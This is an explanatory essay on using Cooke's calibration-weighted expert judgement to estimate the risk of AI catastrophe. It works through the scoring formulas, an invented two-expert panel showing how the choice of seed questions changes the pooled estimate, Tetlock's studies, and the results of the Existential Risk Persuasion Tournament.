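# Which AI experts calibration weighting would empower, and whether that is legitimate

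## How calibration weighting works and which AI experts it would compare

Calibration weighting combines the estimates of several experts, giving each expert influence according to how well they did on questions with known answers. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can yet measure. Past studies have applied it to melting ice sheets, food-borne disease and the arrival of Asian carp in Lake Erie. The danger from advanced artificial intelligence is also hard to measure, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to compute a rate. Governments and companies are making decisions anyway, and the people they might ask give probabilities that differ by more than a hundredfold. Weighting those people by tested accuracy seems an obvious remedy, and its effect on the combined estimate depends on how the scoring works and who takes the test.

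### Why the estimates need combining

A regulator who wants to know whether the expected harm from a system exceeds some limit needs one probability distribution, but a panel of ten experts supplies ten. A facilitator can lead the experts towards agreement through discussion, or an analyst can collect their answers separately and combine them with a formula. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, regard the formula as more transparent. Listening only to the most trusted adviser is also a way of combining answers, because it gives that adviser a weight of one and everybody else a weight of zero.

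The usual formula is a weighted average of the experts' distributions. Suppose nine members of a panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1 percent and a tenth puts it at 30 percent. The equally weighted average is about 3.1 percent, nearly all of it due to the tenth member. Depending on the weight that member receives, the result could be anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percent.

Equal weighting is easy to explain and doesn't require testing the experts. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, objects that it treats differences in performance between experts as noise. That is a little strong, since one can believe the differences are real and still doubt that a short test will detect them. Hanea and Nane, who favour performance weights, grant that equal weights often do well when only a central estimate matters, but claim that performance weights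 do better when the spread of the uncertainty matters too.

### Scoring the experts

The best-known form of calibration weighting is the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. It needs two kinds of questions. The target question is the one the study exists to answer, such as the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Seed questions are used only to score the experts. The people running the study know the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. The experts need not know the exact answers, but they should be able to give ranges that contain them.

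For each question, an expert gives three percentiles. The expert believes the true value has a 5 percent chance of being below the 5th percentile, even odds of being above or below the 50th (the median), and a 5 percent chance of being above the 95th. For example, an expert asked to predict the top score any AI system will reach on some coding test by December might answer 40, 55 and 70.

Those three numbers cut the range of possible answers into four bins. If the expert's percentiles are accurate, then over many questions 5 percent of the true answers will land in the lowest bin, 45 percent in each of the two middle bins and 5 percent in the highest. These are the expected shares, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts where the answers to the seed questions really landed, which gives the observed shares, s, and measures the gap between the two:

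I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This quantity, the relative information of s with respect to p, is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The analyst then multiplies I by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions. If the answers were independent draws from the distributions the expert stated, 2N·I would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the area under that curve beyond the expert's own value, which is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as this expert's if the stated ranges were statistically accurate. A higher score therefore means the answers fit the expert's stated ranges better.

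Working the formula through for ten seed questions shows how it behaves:

| Answers in each bin, lowest to highest | 2N·I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The top row is the best result possible with ten seeds, because ten answers cannot split into shares of exactly 5 and 45 percent. Hanea and Nane note that a perfect score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds. An expert whose 90 percent ranges miss the answer six times in ten scores about 450 times lower than one whose ranges miss twice. The row with all ten answers in a single bin matters a good deal for AI. That expert's ranges contained the truth every time, but the truth was always above the expert's median. A steady lean in one direction, such as always expecting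 slightly less progress than occurs, lowers the score almost as much as gross overconfidence.

Low calibration scores are common among experts. Hanea and Nane found that 73 percent of 322 experts from studies completed before 2006 scored below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

### Information, and the price of a long tail

Calibration alone would reward anyone who gave very wide ranges with sensible medians. The classical model therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which measures how far an expert's distribution departs from a flat one over a set range. To set the range for each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and, for a seed question, the true answer, then adds a margin, usually 10 percent, at each end. The model spreads the expert's probability evenly between the stated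 percentiles. For each seed question, it then computes the same kind of sum as before, but compares the probability in each bin with the fraction of the range the bin occupies. The information score is the average of these sums.

In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, a question has a range of 0 to 100. Percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 get an information score of 1.14, while percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 get 0.55. So if calibration stays equal, an expert who doubles the width of their range loses about half their weight. Stretching only the upper end has a similar effect, since the formula gives 0.57 for percentiles of 40, 50 and 95. The score also depends on how concentrated the probability is within the expert's range. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 get 1.15, slightly more than 40, 50 and 60, because 45 percent of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

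So an expert who thinks AI progress might suddenly jump, and says so with a high 95th percentile, loses only about half their weight on the questions concerned. Raising the median as well is far riskier, because if no jump comes during the test period, all ten answers may fall below the expert's medians, and the calibration score would then drop to 0.001.

One expert's long tail also makes the rest of the panel score as better informed, because it stretches the range against which the analyst measures everyone. When answers span several orders of magnitude, as estimates of AI risk do, the analyst can measure information on a logarithmic scale, which changes the penalty again. Hanea and Nane suggest switching at four orders of magnitude, a rule of thumb they say is based on experience rather than theory.

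Cooke reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. The analyst multiplies the two, so calibration nearly always determines the ranking, and information separates experts whose calibration is similar. Cooke designed the model this way so that experts could not make up for inaccurate ranges by making them narrow. He does not claim that the product follows from the laws of probability, and compares the problem to engineering a bicycle, which obeys Newton's laws but could not be derived from them.

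### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, divided by the sum of these products across the panel so that the weights add up to one. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get zero weight. The cutoff is meant to ensure that in the long run experts do best by stating what they really believe, but the theory does not determine where to set it. Cooke describes three practices, in which the analyst sets the cutoff so low that everyone keeps some weight, fixes it at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or searches for the value that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

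The search typically leaves one or two experts with all the weight. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports the same in simulated panels of eight experts and 20 seeds, where the optimised weights gave an effective panel size of 1.2 to 1.5 people. Defenders reply that experts with zero weight still help to set the range for each question, and that the experts who receive weight usually cover what the others knew. That is plausible for a panel of volcanologists who share a body of theory, but much less so for a panel on AI risk, whose members disagree about which theory applies.

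Ten questions also provide little evidence to justify such large differences in influence. Cooke himself says they can reveal only gross differences between experts. Hanea and Nane ask for at least 15 where time allows, and warn against reading anything into the difference between two scores when both are above about 0.05. In their example, two experts gave identical ranges on ten questions, but one happened to place four medians exactly on the true answer. Because of how the method assigns ties to bins, that expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83. Hanea and Nane's advice implies treating the two as equals, but the weighting formula would give the higher scorer about twice the influence.

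The calculation also assumes that the seed questions are independent, but questions about AI seldom are. If a new model beats expectations in programming, it will probably do so in mathematics too, and an expert who was wrong about one will be wrong about both. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables* proposes a correction for this dependence. When the weights were calculated without searching for the best cutoff, the corrected scores spread weight more evenly and gave more of it to the badly calibrated experts, because errors on linked questions are weaker evidence against them.

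### What could serve as a seed question

Calibration weighting depends on transfer, the assumption that accuracy on the seed questions indicates accuracy on the target question. Hanea and Nane call this one of the model's main assumptions and rank seed questions by how well they support it. The best are predictions from the same field as the target, with answers due soon after the experts reply. Unpublished past results from that field, or predictions from a neighbouring one, are acceptable. Past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

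Calibration questions can sometimes be close to the target question. In one study, the target question was how a parasite affects a species of oyster. The combination was new and data were lacking, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. There are no similarly close questions for an AI catastrophe. Analysts can ask about benchmark scores, company revenues, the number of reported incidents or the dates of new laws, but each of these is closer to some experts' work than to others'.

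Seed questions should resemble the target question in form as well as subject. Hanea and Nane want them to have exactly the same format, because skill at one sort of judgement may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. This is a problem for studies of AI risk, because the classical model, as practitioners use it, deals with continuous quantities, and "will there be a catastrophe by 2100?" is a yes-or-no question. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but it needs many more seed questions and analysts have hardly used it. A study of AI risk would have to either recast the target as a quantity, such as the number of deaths from AI-related accidents by a certain date, or apply weights that experts earned on quantities to a probability.

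### The experts on the panel

Four kinds of people have a claim to sit on such a panel. These categories are simplified, and many real experts fit more than one.

Generalist forecasters are chosen for their accuracy on short-run questions across many subjects. Those who rank near the top of forecasting tournaments are called superforecasters. They usually know less about AI than the rest of the panel, but they claim skill at turning scattered evidence into a probability. They ask how often comparable things have happened, adjust for the particulars of the case, and revise as news comes in. This method tends to start from a very low number when the question is whether civilisation will end. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that participants in a workshop of 22 specialists thought good generalists could match domain experts on some estimates.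 The participants left open whether that extends to questions such as how much a given AI capability would help at one particular step of a cyberattack.

Trend extrapolators work from measured series, such as the computing power used in training, benchmark scores, the length of task a system can finish alone, and revenue. They claim to know how fast these measures are changing and to have reasons for expecting the trends to continue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, argues that some of these series have real predictive value because hardware economics and large investments support them. Trends can be used to estimate when a system may be able to do something, but they are much less informative about whether harm follows, so extrapolators who give a probability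 of catastrophe need other evidence for that part of the estimate.

Machine-learning engineers, whom surveys often call AI researchers, build or study the systems. They know which results are fragile, which obstacles have resisted years of work and what a benchmark fails to test, and they reason from how the systems work. But none of this trains them to state probabilities. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a 2016 survey of researchers in which two questions meant to be logically equivalent drew median answers of 45 and 120 years for machines outperforming people. Forecasts also differ between groups of engineers. In the paper's own survey, people at a conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two mainstream machine-learning and AI conferences.

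Risk theorists base their estimates mainly on arguments about how very capable systems would behave, including what goals they might acquire, whether people could correct them, and whether they would have reason to resist. Many expect a discontinuity, a change much faster than earlier trends would suggest, after which past behaviour is a poor guide. Jackson and colleagues describe this tradition as focused on improbable but very damaging events with few precedents, and say that most of its work remains qualitative, conveying uncertainty through narrative and multiple scenarios. A theorist may therefore come to the test with little practice in giving percentiles, which is a handicap under the classical model but has no bearing on whether the theorist's arguments are sound.

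These types overlap in practice. An engineer may also use a forecasting site, and a theorist may base a timeline on a plot of computing power. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. The classical model would give weights to individuals rather than schools of thought, so a school would gain or lose influence only if its members tended to do well or badly together.

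That is likely, because some claims to knowledge are easier to test than others. The generalist claims to be well calibrated, and almost any set of seed questions tests that. Near-term technical questions test the extrapolator's slope directly and the engineer's knowledge in part. They barely test the theorist's central claim, which is about systems that do not exist yet. A theorist can fail the test and still be right about the target, or pass it by being good at guessing benchmark scores, a skill unrelated to the theory.

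### Expert elicitation in AI risk so far

No published study of AI risk appears to have weighted its experts by calibration, though the field is young and scattered enough that one could be easy to miss.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closest in 2018, when they surveyed people attending three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. They included four calibration questions to gauge forecasting skill. These asked, among other things, whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019, whether fully automated cars would be available by the end of 2021 and, at one venue, whether an AI team would beat professionals at the video game Dota 2. The paper appeared before the 2021 date had passed. They combined the main forecasts by taking medians, without using the calibration scores, and four yes-or-no questions could not have supported classical-model weights anyway.

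In more recent work, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a scenario such as a cyberattack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. They estimate these quantities using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group and revise them privately before analysts combine them. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. Calibration is used only for training. The experts do simple calibration exercises beforehand, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion.

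The combining step amounts to equal weighting. A computer runs the model many times, each time drawing one expert at random, with equal probability, and using that expert's numbers throughout. To switch to calibration weighting, the analysts would only have to make the probabilities unequal, but finding seed questions that justified the change would be harder.

One application of the method suggests that scoring experts would reveal differences between them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) took nine cybersecurity experts through two rounds of estimates for one attack scenario and found that the experts differed greatly in how confident they were about their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage.

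Other studies have selected or weighted experts by credentials or consistency. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe various harms would be over five years. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the panel consisted of language models playing experts, and those whose answers changed least from round to round got more weight, even if their answers were wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) does use Cooke's weights, but to combine several language models' answers to exam-style questions with known answers. Accuracy rose from 85.9 percent with five seed questions per subject to 87.4 percent with fifty.

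No one now has fifty good seed questions for AI risk. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts to calibrate against among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Jackson and colleagues point out that simply waiting for more forecasts to resolve is an unattractive solution, because the outcomes that would validate a model of catastrophe are the ones the model is meant to help avoid.

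## A constructed panel in which the choice of questions decides the risk estimate

The organiser of a weighted panel on AI risk has to write the seed questions, and two reasonable organisers could write very different ones. The following example shows how much this choice can change the panel's risk estimate. Its experts, questions and answers are invented, but its two individual risk estimates match those of the sceptical and the concerned forecasters in a follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity.

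### Two experts and twenty questions

A generalist forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent. A second expert, perhaps a trend extrapolator, expects fast change and puts the chance at 20 percent. Both give equally narrow ranges on the seed questions, so their information scores are equal and cancel out of the weights.

Seed set A has ten questions about AI benchmark scores and company revenue, all from years of fast progress. Seed set B has ten about deaths, accidents, job losses and economic growth, all of which stayed near their old values. The organiser words every question so that a higher number means more change.

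In set A, the fast-change expert's four bins, from lowest to highest, contain (1, 4, 4, 1) of the true answers, the best result possible with ten questions. The generalist, who expected slower progress, gets (0, 2, 4, 4). In set B, the generalist gets (1, 4, 4, 1), while the fast-change expert, who expected more disruption than occurred, gets (4, 4, 2, 0).

To score the generalist on set A, the analyst compares the observed shares of 0, 20, 40 and 40 percent with the expected 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent:

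I = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05)

I = −0.1622 − 0.0471 + 0.8318 = 0.6225

Multiplying by 2N, which is 20, gives 12.45, and so a calibration score of 0.0060. Most of the mismatch comes from the last term, because four answers landed above the 95th percentile when the generalist's ranges implied an average of half an answer. The fast-change expert has a mismatch of only 0.89 and a score of 0.828. The weights and the pooled risk follow:

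Weight of the fast-change expert = 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.0060) = 0.9928

Pooled risk = 0.9928 × 20% + 0.0072 × 0.12% = 19.9%

With set B the scores swap, because the formula treats errors in both directions alike. The pooled risk is then 0.0072 × 20% + 0.9928 × 0.12%, or 0.26 percent. More than half of that comes from the fast-change expert, who now has only 0.7 percent of the weight.

An organiser who wanted to be fair might use all twenty questions. The fast-change expert's counts become (5, 8, 6, 1) and the generalist's (1, 6, 8, 5). Each has a relative information of 0.2336. Multiplying this by 40 gives 9.34, which corresponds to a score of 0.025. Their weights are equal, and the pooled risk is 10.1 percent.

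| Seed questions | Score, fast-change expert | Score, generalist | Weight on fast-change expert | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.83 | 0.006 | 99.3% | 19.9% |
| Set B | 0.006 | 0.83 | 0.7% | 0.26% |
| Both sets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 50% | 10.1% |
| Both sets, plus one more question on AI progress | 0.034 | 0.005 | 87% | 17.3% |
| Both sets, plus one more question on social effects | 0.005 | 0.034 | 13% | 2.8% |

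The last two rows show what happens if the true answer to the extra question falls just outside one expert's 90 percent range but inside the other's. Within the second range, it lies on the same side of the median as the first expert's miss. One such question moves the pooled estimate from 10.1 percent to either 17.3 or 2.8 percent. The balance between the sets is therefore fragile, and the 10.1 percent is no better supported than the figures on either side of it.

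A cutoff makes the problem worse. At the conventional 0.05, only the fast-change expert passes on set A, giving a pooled risk of 20 percent, and only the generalist passes on set B, giving 0.12 percent. On all twenty questions, both experts fall below the cutoff, so there is no estimate. Changing the cutoff does not help, because the two experts have identical scores on the full set and any value that keeps one also keeps the other.

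The generalist underestimated the speed of technical progress, and the fast-change expert overestimated how quickly that progress would alter the world. Supporters of set A could point out that a catastrophe requires very capable systems, so an expert who keeps underestimating capabilities will be late to see it coming. Supporters of set B could answer that a catastrophe consists of deaths and social collapse, and that the dispute is about whether capable systems would lead to such harm. Both arguments are sensible, and the scoring formula provides no basis for choosing between them.

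### Why one expert ends up with nearly all the weight

Six of the ten answers in set A fell inside the generalist's stated ranges, yet the fast-change expert gets 138 times as much influence. The ratio is this large because the tail of the chi-square curve shrinks roughly exponentially as the mismatch grows, and more questions magnify the mismatch. If set A had twenty questions and the answers fell in the same proportions, the ratio would be about 38,000 to one.

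Much of the extra confidence is spurious when one fast year drives all twenty answers, because the second ten questions are not fully independent of the first ten. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* measures the effect of such dependence using simulated experts whose ranges were accurate. With ten independent questions, 2.9 percent of these experts scored below 0.05. That share rose to 14.3 percent with ten strongly correlated questions and to 68.4 percent with a hundred. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in the study's model, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

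Linked questions penalise some experts more than others. Some of the simulated experts were generalists only in the sense that they knew the overall spread of outcomes but nothing about the individual questions. Others had partial information about each question, and so about the common surprise. With eight experts and 20 strongly linked questions, about a quarter of the accurate generalists scored below 0.05. The generalist in set A could also be an accurate expert with a low score, penalised ten times for one surprise, and so could the fast-change expert in set B.

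If the analyst counts the ten questions in each set as only five independent ones, the pooled risk is 18.1 percent with set A and 2.1 percent with set B. This discount is slightly heavier than the simulation study's main estimates for three real panels. It makes the weights less extreme, which shrinks the gap from a factor of 76 to about nine. It does not make the questions more relevant, and the expert who dominated each set before still does.

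*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables* reanalyzes 45 published studies and shows that weight also concentrates in real panels. In a panel on political violence, all 15 experts who had answered every question scored below 0.001, and one of them received 98.2 percent of the weight. In a panel on oil and economic growth, one expert received all the weight with a score of 0.011. These two experts were the best calibrated on their panels, but the correct answers still matched their stated ranges poorly.

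In the simulated panels of eight, weights calculated without searching for a cutoff reduced the error on new questions by roughly 14 to 19 percent compared with equal weighting. These weights spread influence over the equivalent of 2.8 to 4.6 experts. Optimised weights, which left the equivalent of one or two experts, gained at most 6 percent and sometimes did slightly worse than equal weighting. So performance can carry useful information even when giving all the weight to the top scorer wastes it. But the new questions came from the same simulated process as the seeds, which is the most favourable case for transfer, and a panel on AI catastrophe has no comparable guarantee.

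### Where engineers and risk theorists fit

Machine-learning engineers would do best on a third kind of seed set. An organiser could ask how far a model's score will fall on freshly written test items, how much computing power a new training method will save, or how many tasks in a company's trial an AI agent will finish without help. Engineers who know why systems fail have an advantage on these questions over people who only extrapolate trends. But the engineers with the most relevant knowledge may work for the companies that produce the answers, and if they have already seen the results, the questions measure their access to information rather than their judgement.

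Specialist questions can identify specialists. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Cooke's weights could raise a language model's influence in the academic subjects where it was reliable without raising it in others. A single set of weights for all subjects worked well when the models' quality was stable across them. Weighting by subject depends on knowing which subject the target question belongs to. That is clear for a biology exam question, but the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on engineering, economics, politics and the behaviour of systems nobody has built.

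The effect of an engineering test on the pooled risk is also not obvious. The fast-change expert and the generalist in the example have one risk estimate each, so moving weight between them has a predictable effect. But engineers hold a wide range of views about catastrophe. A test on training efficiency might select an engineer who puts the risk at 0.1 percent or one who puts it at 30 percent, and the organiser would have no reason to think that the engineer's skill explained the estimate.

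Suppose a risk theorist thinks AI will progress smoothly for another ten years and then change abruptly once systems can improve themselves. On questions that resolve within two years, the theorist should give the same answers as a colleague who expects no abrupt change. The two would receive identical scores and equal weights, even if one put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. The test could show whether they are overconfident about ordinary progress, but none of its questions bear on whether the abrupt change will happen.

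Even if a theorist thinks the jump could come during the test, their answers may barely reflect that belief. If they see a 3 percent chance of an upward jump within the period, their stated 95th percentile moves only to where their 98th would otherwise have been. The 3 percent lies beyond it, where experts give no detail under the classical model. If no jump occurs, that is only weak evidence against the theorist, who gave that outcome 97 percent. It favors a colleague who gave it 100 percent by a factor of only about 1.03, yet the weights on a panel can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

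Calibration questions are a real test only for theorists who expect a jump soon enough to raise the median. Calibration weighting can therefore penalise theorists who predict that the jump will come soon, but not those who expect it later.

### How an organiser can settle the dispute without intending to

The organiser of set A need not be trying to produce a high estimate. People write questions about what they know, and someone at an AI laboratory will probably think of benchmarks before road deaths. An organiser from public health or insurance might do the opposite. If both apply the classical model correctly, their pooled estimates will differ by a factor of 76, and each estimate will have a record of performance to support it.

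The period covered by the test has a similar effect. Seeds have to resolve soon, so the organiser can usually sample only one or two years. In the political-violence panel, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. The main estimate in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables* is that the 21 seeds carried as much information as about 11 independent ones. If set A had covered a year in which progress stalled, the answers might have piled up in one of the fast-change expert's outer bins instead.

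The time horizon of the questions also matters, because forecasters may earn a reputation at one horizon and then be trusted at another. The Good Judgment Project, which identified the best-known superforecasters, won a tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year away. Success on those questions is good evidence of skill at that range, but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting events in 2100.

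The organiser must also decide what share of the questions should have "nothing much changed" as the answer. The IARPA organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 percent. This excludes questions that teach little, such as whether Canada will invade Norway, but it also excludes very unlikely events, such as a catastrophe with a 0.12 percent chance. Adding many questions whose answer is the status quo makes people who expect little change look accurate, while removing such questions as too easy spares people who expect upheaval much of the penalty for expecting it. The mix of questions also affected which forecasters looked more accurate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

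Some of the selection happens before the organiser writes any questions, because a seed needs an answer that somebody will record by a known date. Benchmark scores and revenues are easy to collect. It is much harder to count accidents that companies keep quiet, cases in which an AI system nearly caused serious damage, or deaths that an AI system partly caused. The quantities with the best data are largely those that trend extrapolators already follow. An organiser who uses whatever has a reliable answer could therefore end up with something close to set A without judging whose theory is right.

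The usual stability check would not reveal any of this. De Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, removed experts or questions from 49 studies and recalculated the scores of the combined estimates. Combinations from larger panels were more stable, while adding questions made some weighting schemes more stable and had no clear effect on others. Removing one question at a time can expose a result that depends on a single lucky answer. But in the invented panel, removing any one question from set A leaves the pooled risk at about 19 percent or more. The result looks stable because the remaining nine questions cover the same subject and the same fast years.

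### Tetlock's attempts to make the scoring fairer

Complaints about unfair tests are older than the dispute over AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock faced them in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study that followed experts' forecasts for almost 20 years. He asked the experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Experts he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and distrusted grand theories, were more accurate than those he called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea widely. Hedgehogs tended to overpredict change, according to LeCompte's review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*.

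Hedgehogs objected to the scoring, and Tetlock altered it to test their objections. Some said they had faced harder questions, so he adjusted for how difficult the outcomes were to predict. Others said their errors were the preferable kind, since a false alarm about a war is better than failing to predict one. For them he added value adjustments, which penalise one kind of error less than the other. Controversy adjustments allowed for disputes about what had really happened. He also tried giving partial credit to forecasters who claimed that an event had almost occurred.

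None of these changes put the hedgehogs ahead. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that no allowance for near misses or right mistakes closed the gap. He also notes that experts readily called their own errors near misses, but almost nobody proposed the same leniency for rivals who had predicted an event that didn't happen. That is a good reason to decide on any allowance for near misses before the answers are known.

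In the classical model, an adjustment that doesn't change the experts' ranking could still change the pooled estimate a great deal, because the weights depend on the size of the scores. Suppose the analyst accepts two of the fast-change expert's four misses in set B as near misses and moves them into the neighbouring bin. The counts become (2, 6, 2, 0) and the expert's score rises from 0.006 to 0.12. The generalist still scores much higher, at 0.83, but the pooled risk rises from 0.26 percent to 2.7 percent. Tetlock was asking which group forecasts better, and his answer stayed the same even when the scoring was quite lenient, but a regulator who needs a number would have to care about every such allowance.

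The adjustments also kept the original questions. According to Collins, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that Tetlock had made experts look worse by asking hard questions that offered only a few answers, all of them sensible. Experts might have done better if some questions had included foolish options for them to reject. Tetlock's results could also mislead when applied to AI. Simple rules that continued the recent past beat the experts, which seems to favour extrapolators, but such rules would predict more rapid growth for a benchmark score and almost no change for the death rate. They would do well on both seed sets and would not directly yield an estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened.

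Some hedgehogs said that the study had been too short to test their theories. This is close to the position of a theorist who expects a late discontinuity, and it has a little support. According to a Long Now Foundation summary of a talk by Tetlock, hedgehogs occasionally got the most distant predictions right, although they did especially badly on long-term forecasts overall. The main objection, given by Collins, is that hedgehogs held conflicting theories, so only a few of them could be right about where the world was heading. A longer test might vindicate one, but that doesn't help anyone choose among them now.

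Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) reports a later defence of hedgehogs, that they do best at conditional forecasts, such as how much the economy will grow if the government adopts a large stimulus. Risk theorists also make conditional claims, such as that people would lose control of a system if it were much more capable than they are and had goals of its own. A fair test would have to include conditional questions like these, but most would never resolve because their conditions would not occur during the study.

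One of Tetlock's findings counts against giving nearly all the weight to the top scorer. The hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' and beat 95 percent of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors tended to cancel out. A panel that had kept only its best hedgehog would have lost most of that benefit. But the benefit depended on the hedgehogs being wrong in different directions. If the risk theorists on an AI panel all expect too much change, averaging their forecasts will preserve the error.

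## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up study

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast both developments over the next few years and the chance that AI, nuclear war or another threat would devastate humanity by 2100. The results can therefore show whether those who did well on the short-run questions held different views about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, held the tournament from June to October 2022.

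### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other threats. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses these two numbers, but her own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk, so there must have been more than 80. About 30 AI experts answered the same questions.

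Karger described the tournament's set-up to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged these into mixed teams, and at the end each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and explained their reasoning in writing. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

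Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, which rewards people for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will forecast. They also gave prizes for good written arguments, hoping that the two sides would persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. Some participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates or doubted that asynchronous comment threads suited such complex subjects.

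The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Commenters on the same announcement point out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. They also point out that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The AI experts' median combines forecasts from people who build AI systems and people who study their dangers, so it does not show whether the two groups disagreed.

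### What each group predicted

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar gives these medians for AI as the cause:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
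| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups gave nearly identical estimates, around 0.004 percent, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, whose frequency scientists can estimate from past data. This is evidence against one possible explanation, which Karger told Rodriguez and Harris he had considered beforehand, that experts handle small probabilities badly and give inflated numbers for every kind of disaster. The groups diverged on AI and nuclear war, where no such record exists.

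The wording of a question can still greatly change answers in this range. According to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the wording had probably swayed the tournament's participants less. Nobody seems to have checked. If the wording did sway them, calibration weighting would only shift influence among estimates that the question format had already distorted.

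The two groups disagreed less about AI progress than about its consequences. Superforecasters expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2060, and experts expected one by 2046. But experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent. Karger thinks this gap helps explain the disagreement about risk, since both groups expected impressive systems but only the experts thought it fairly likely that these would transform the economy abruptly.

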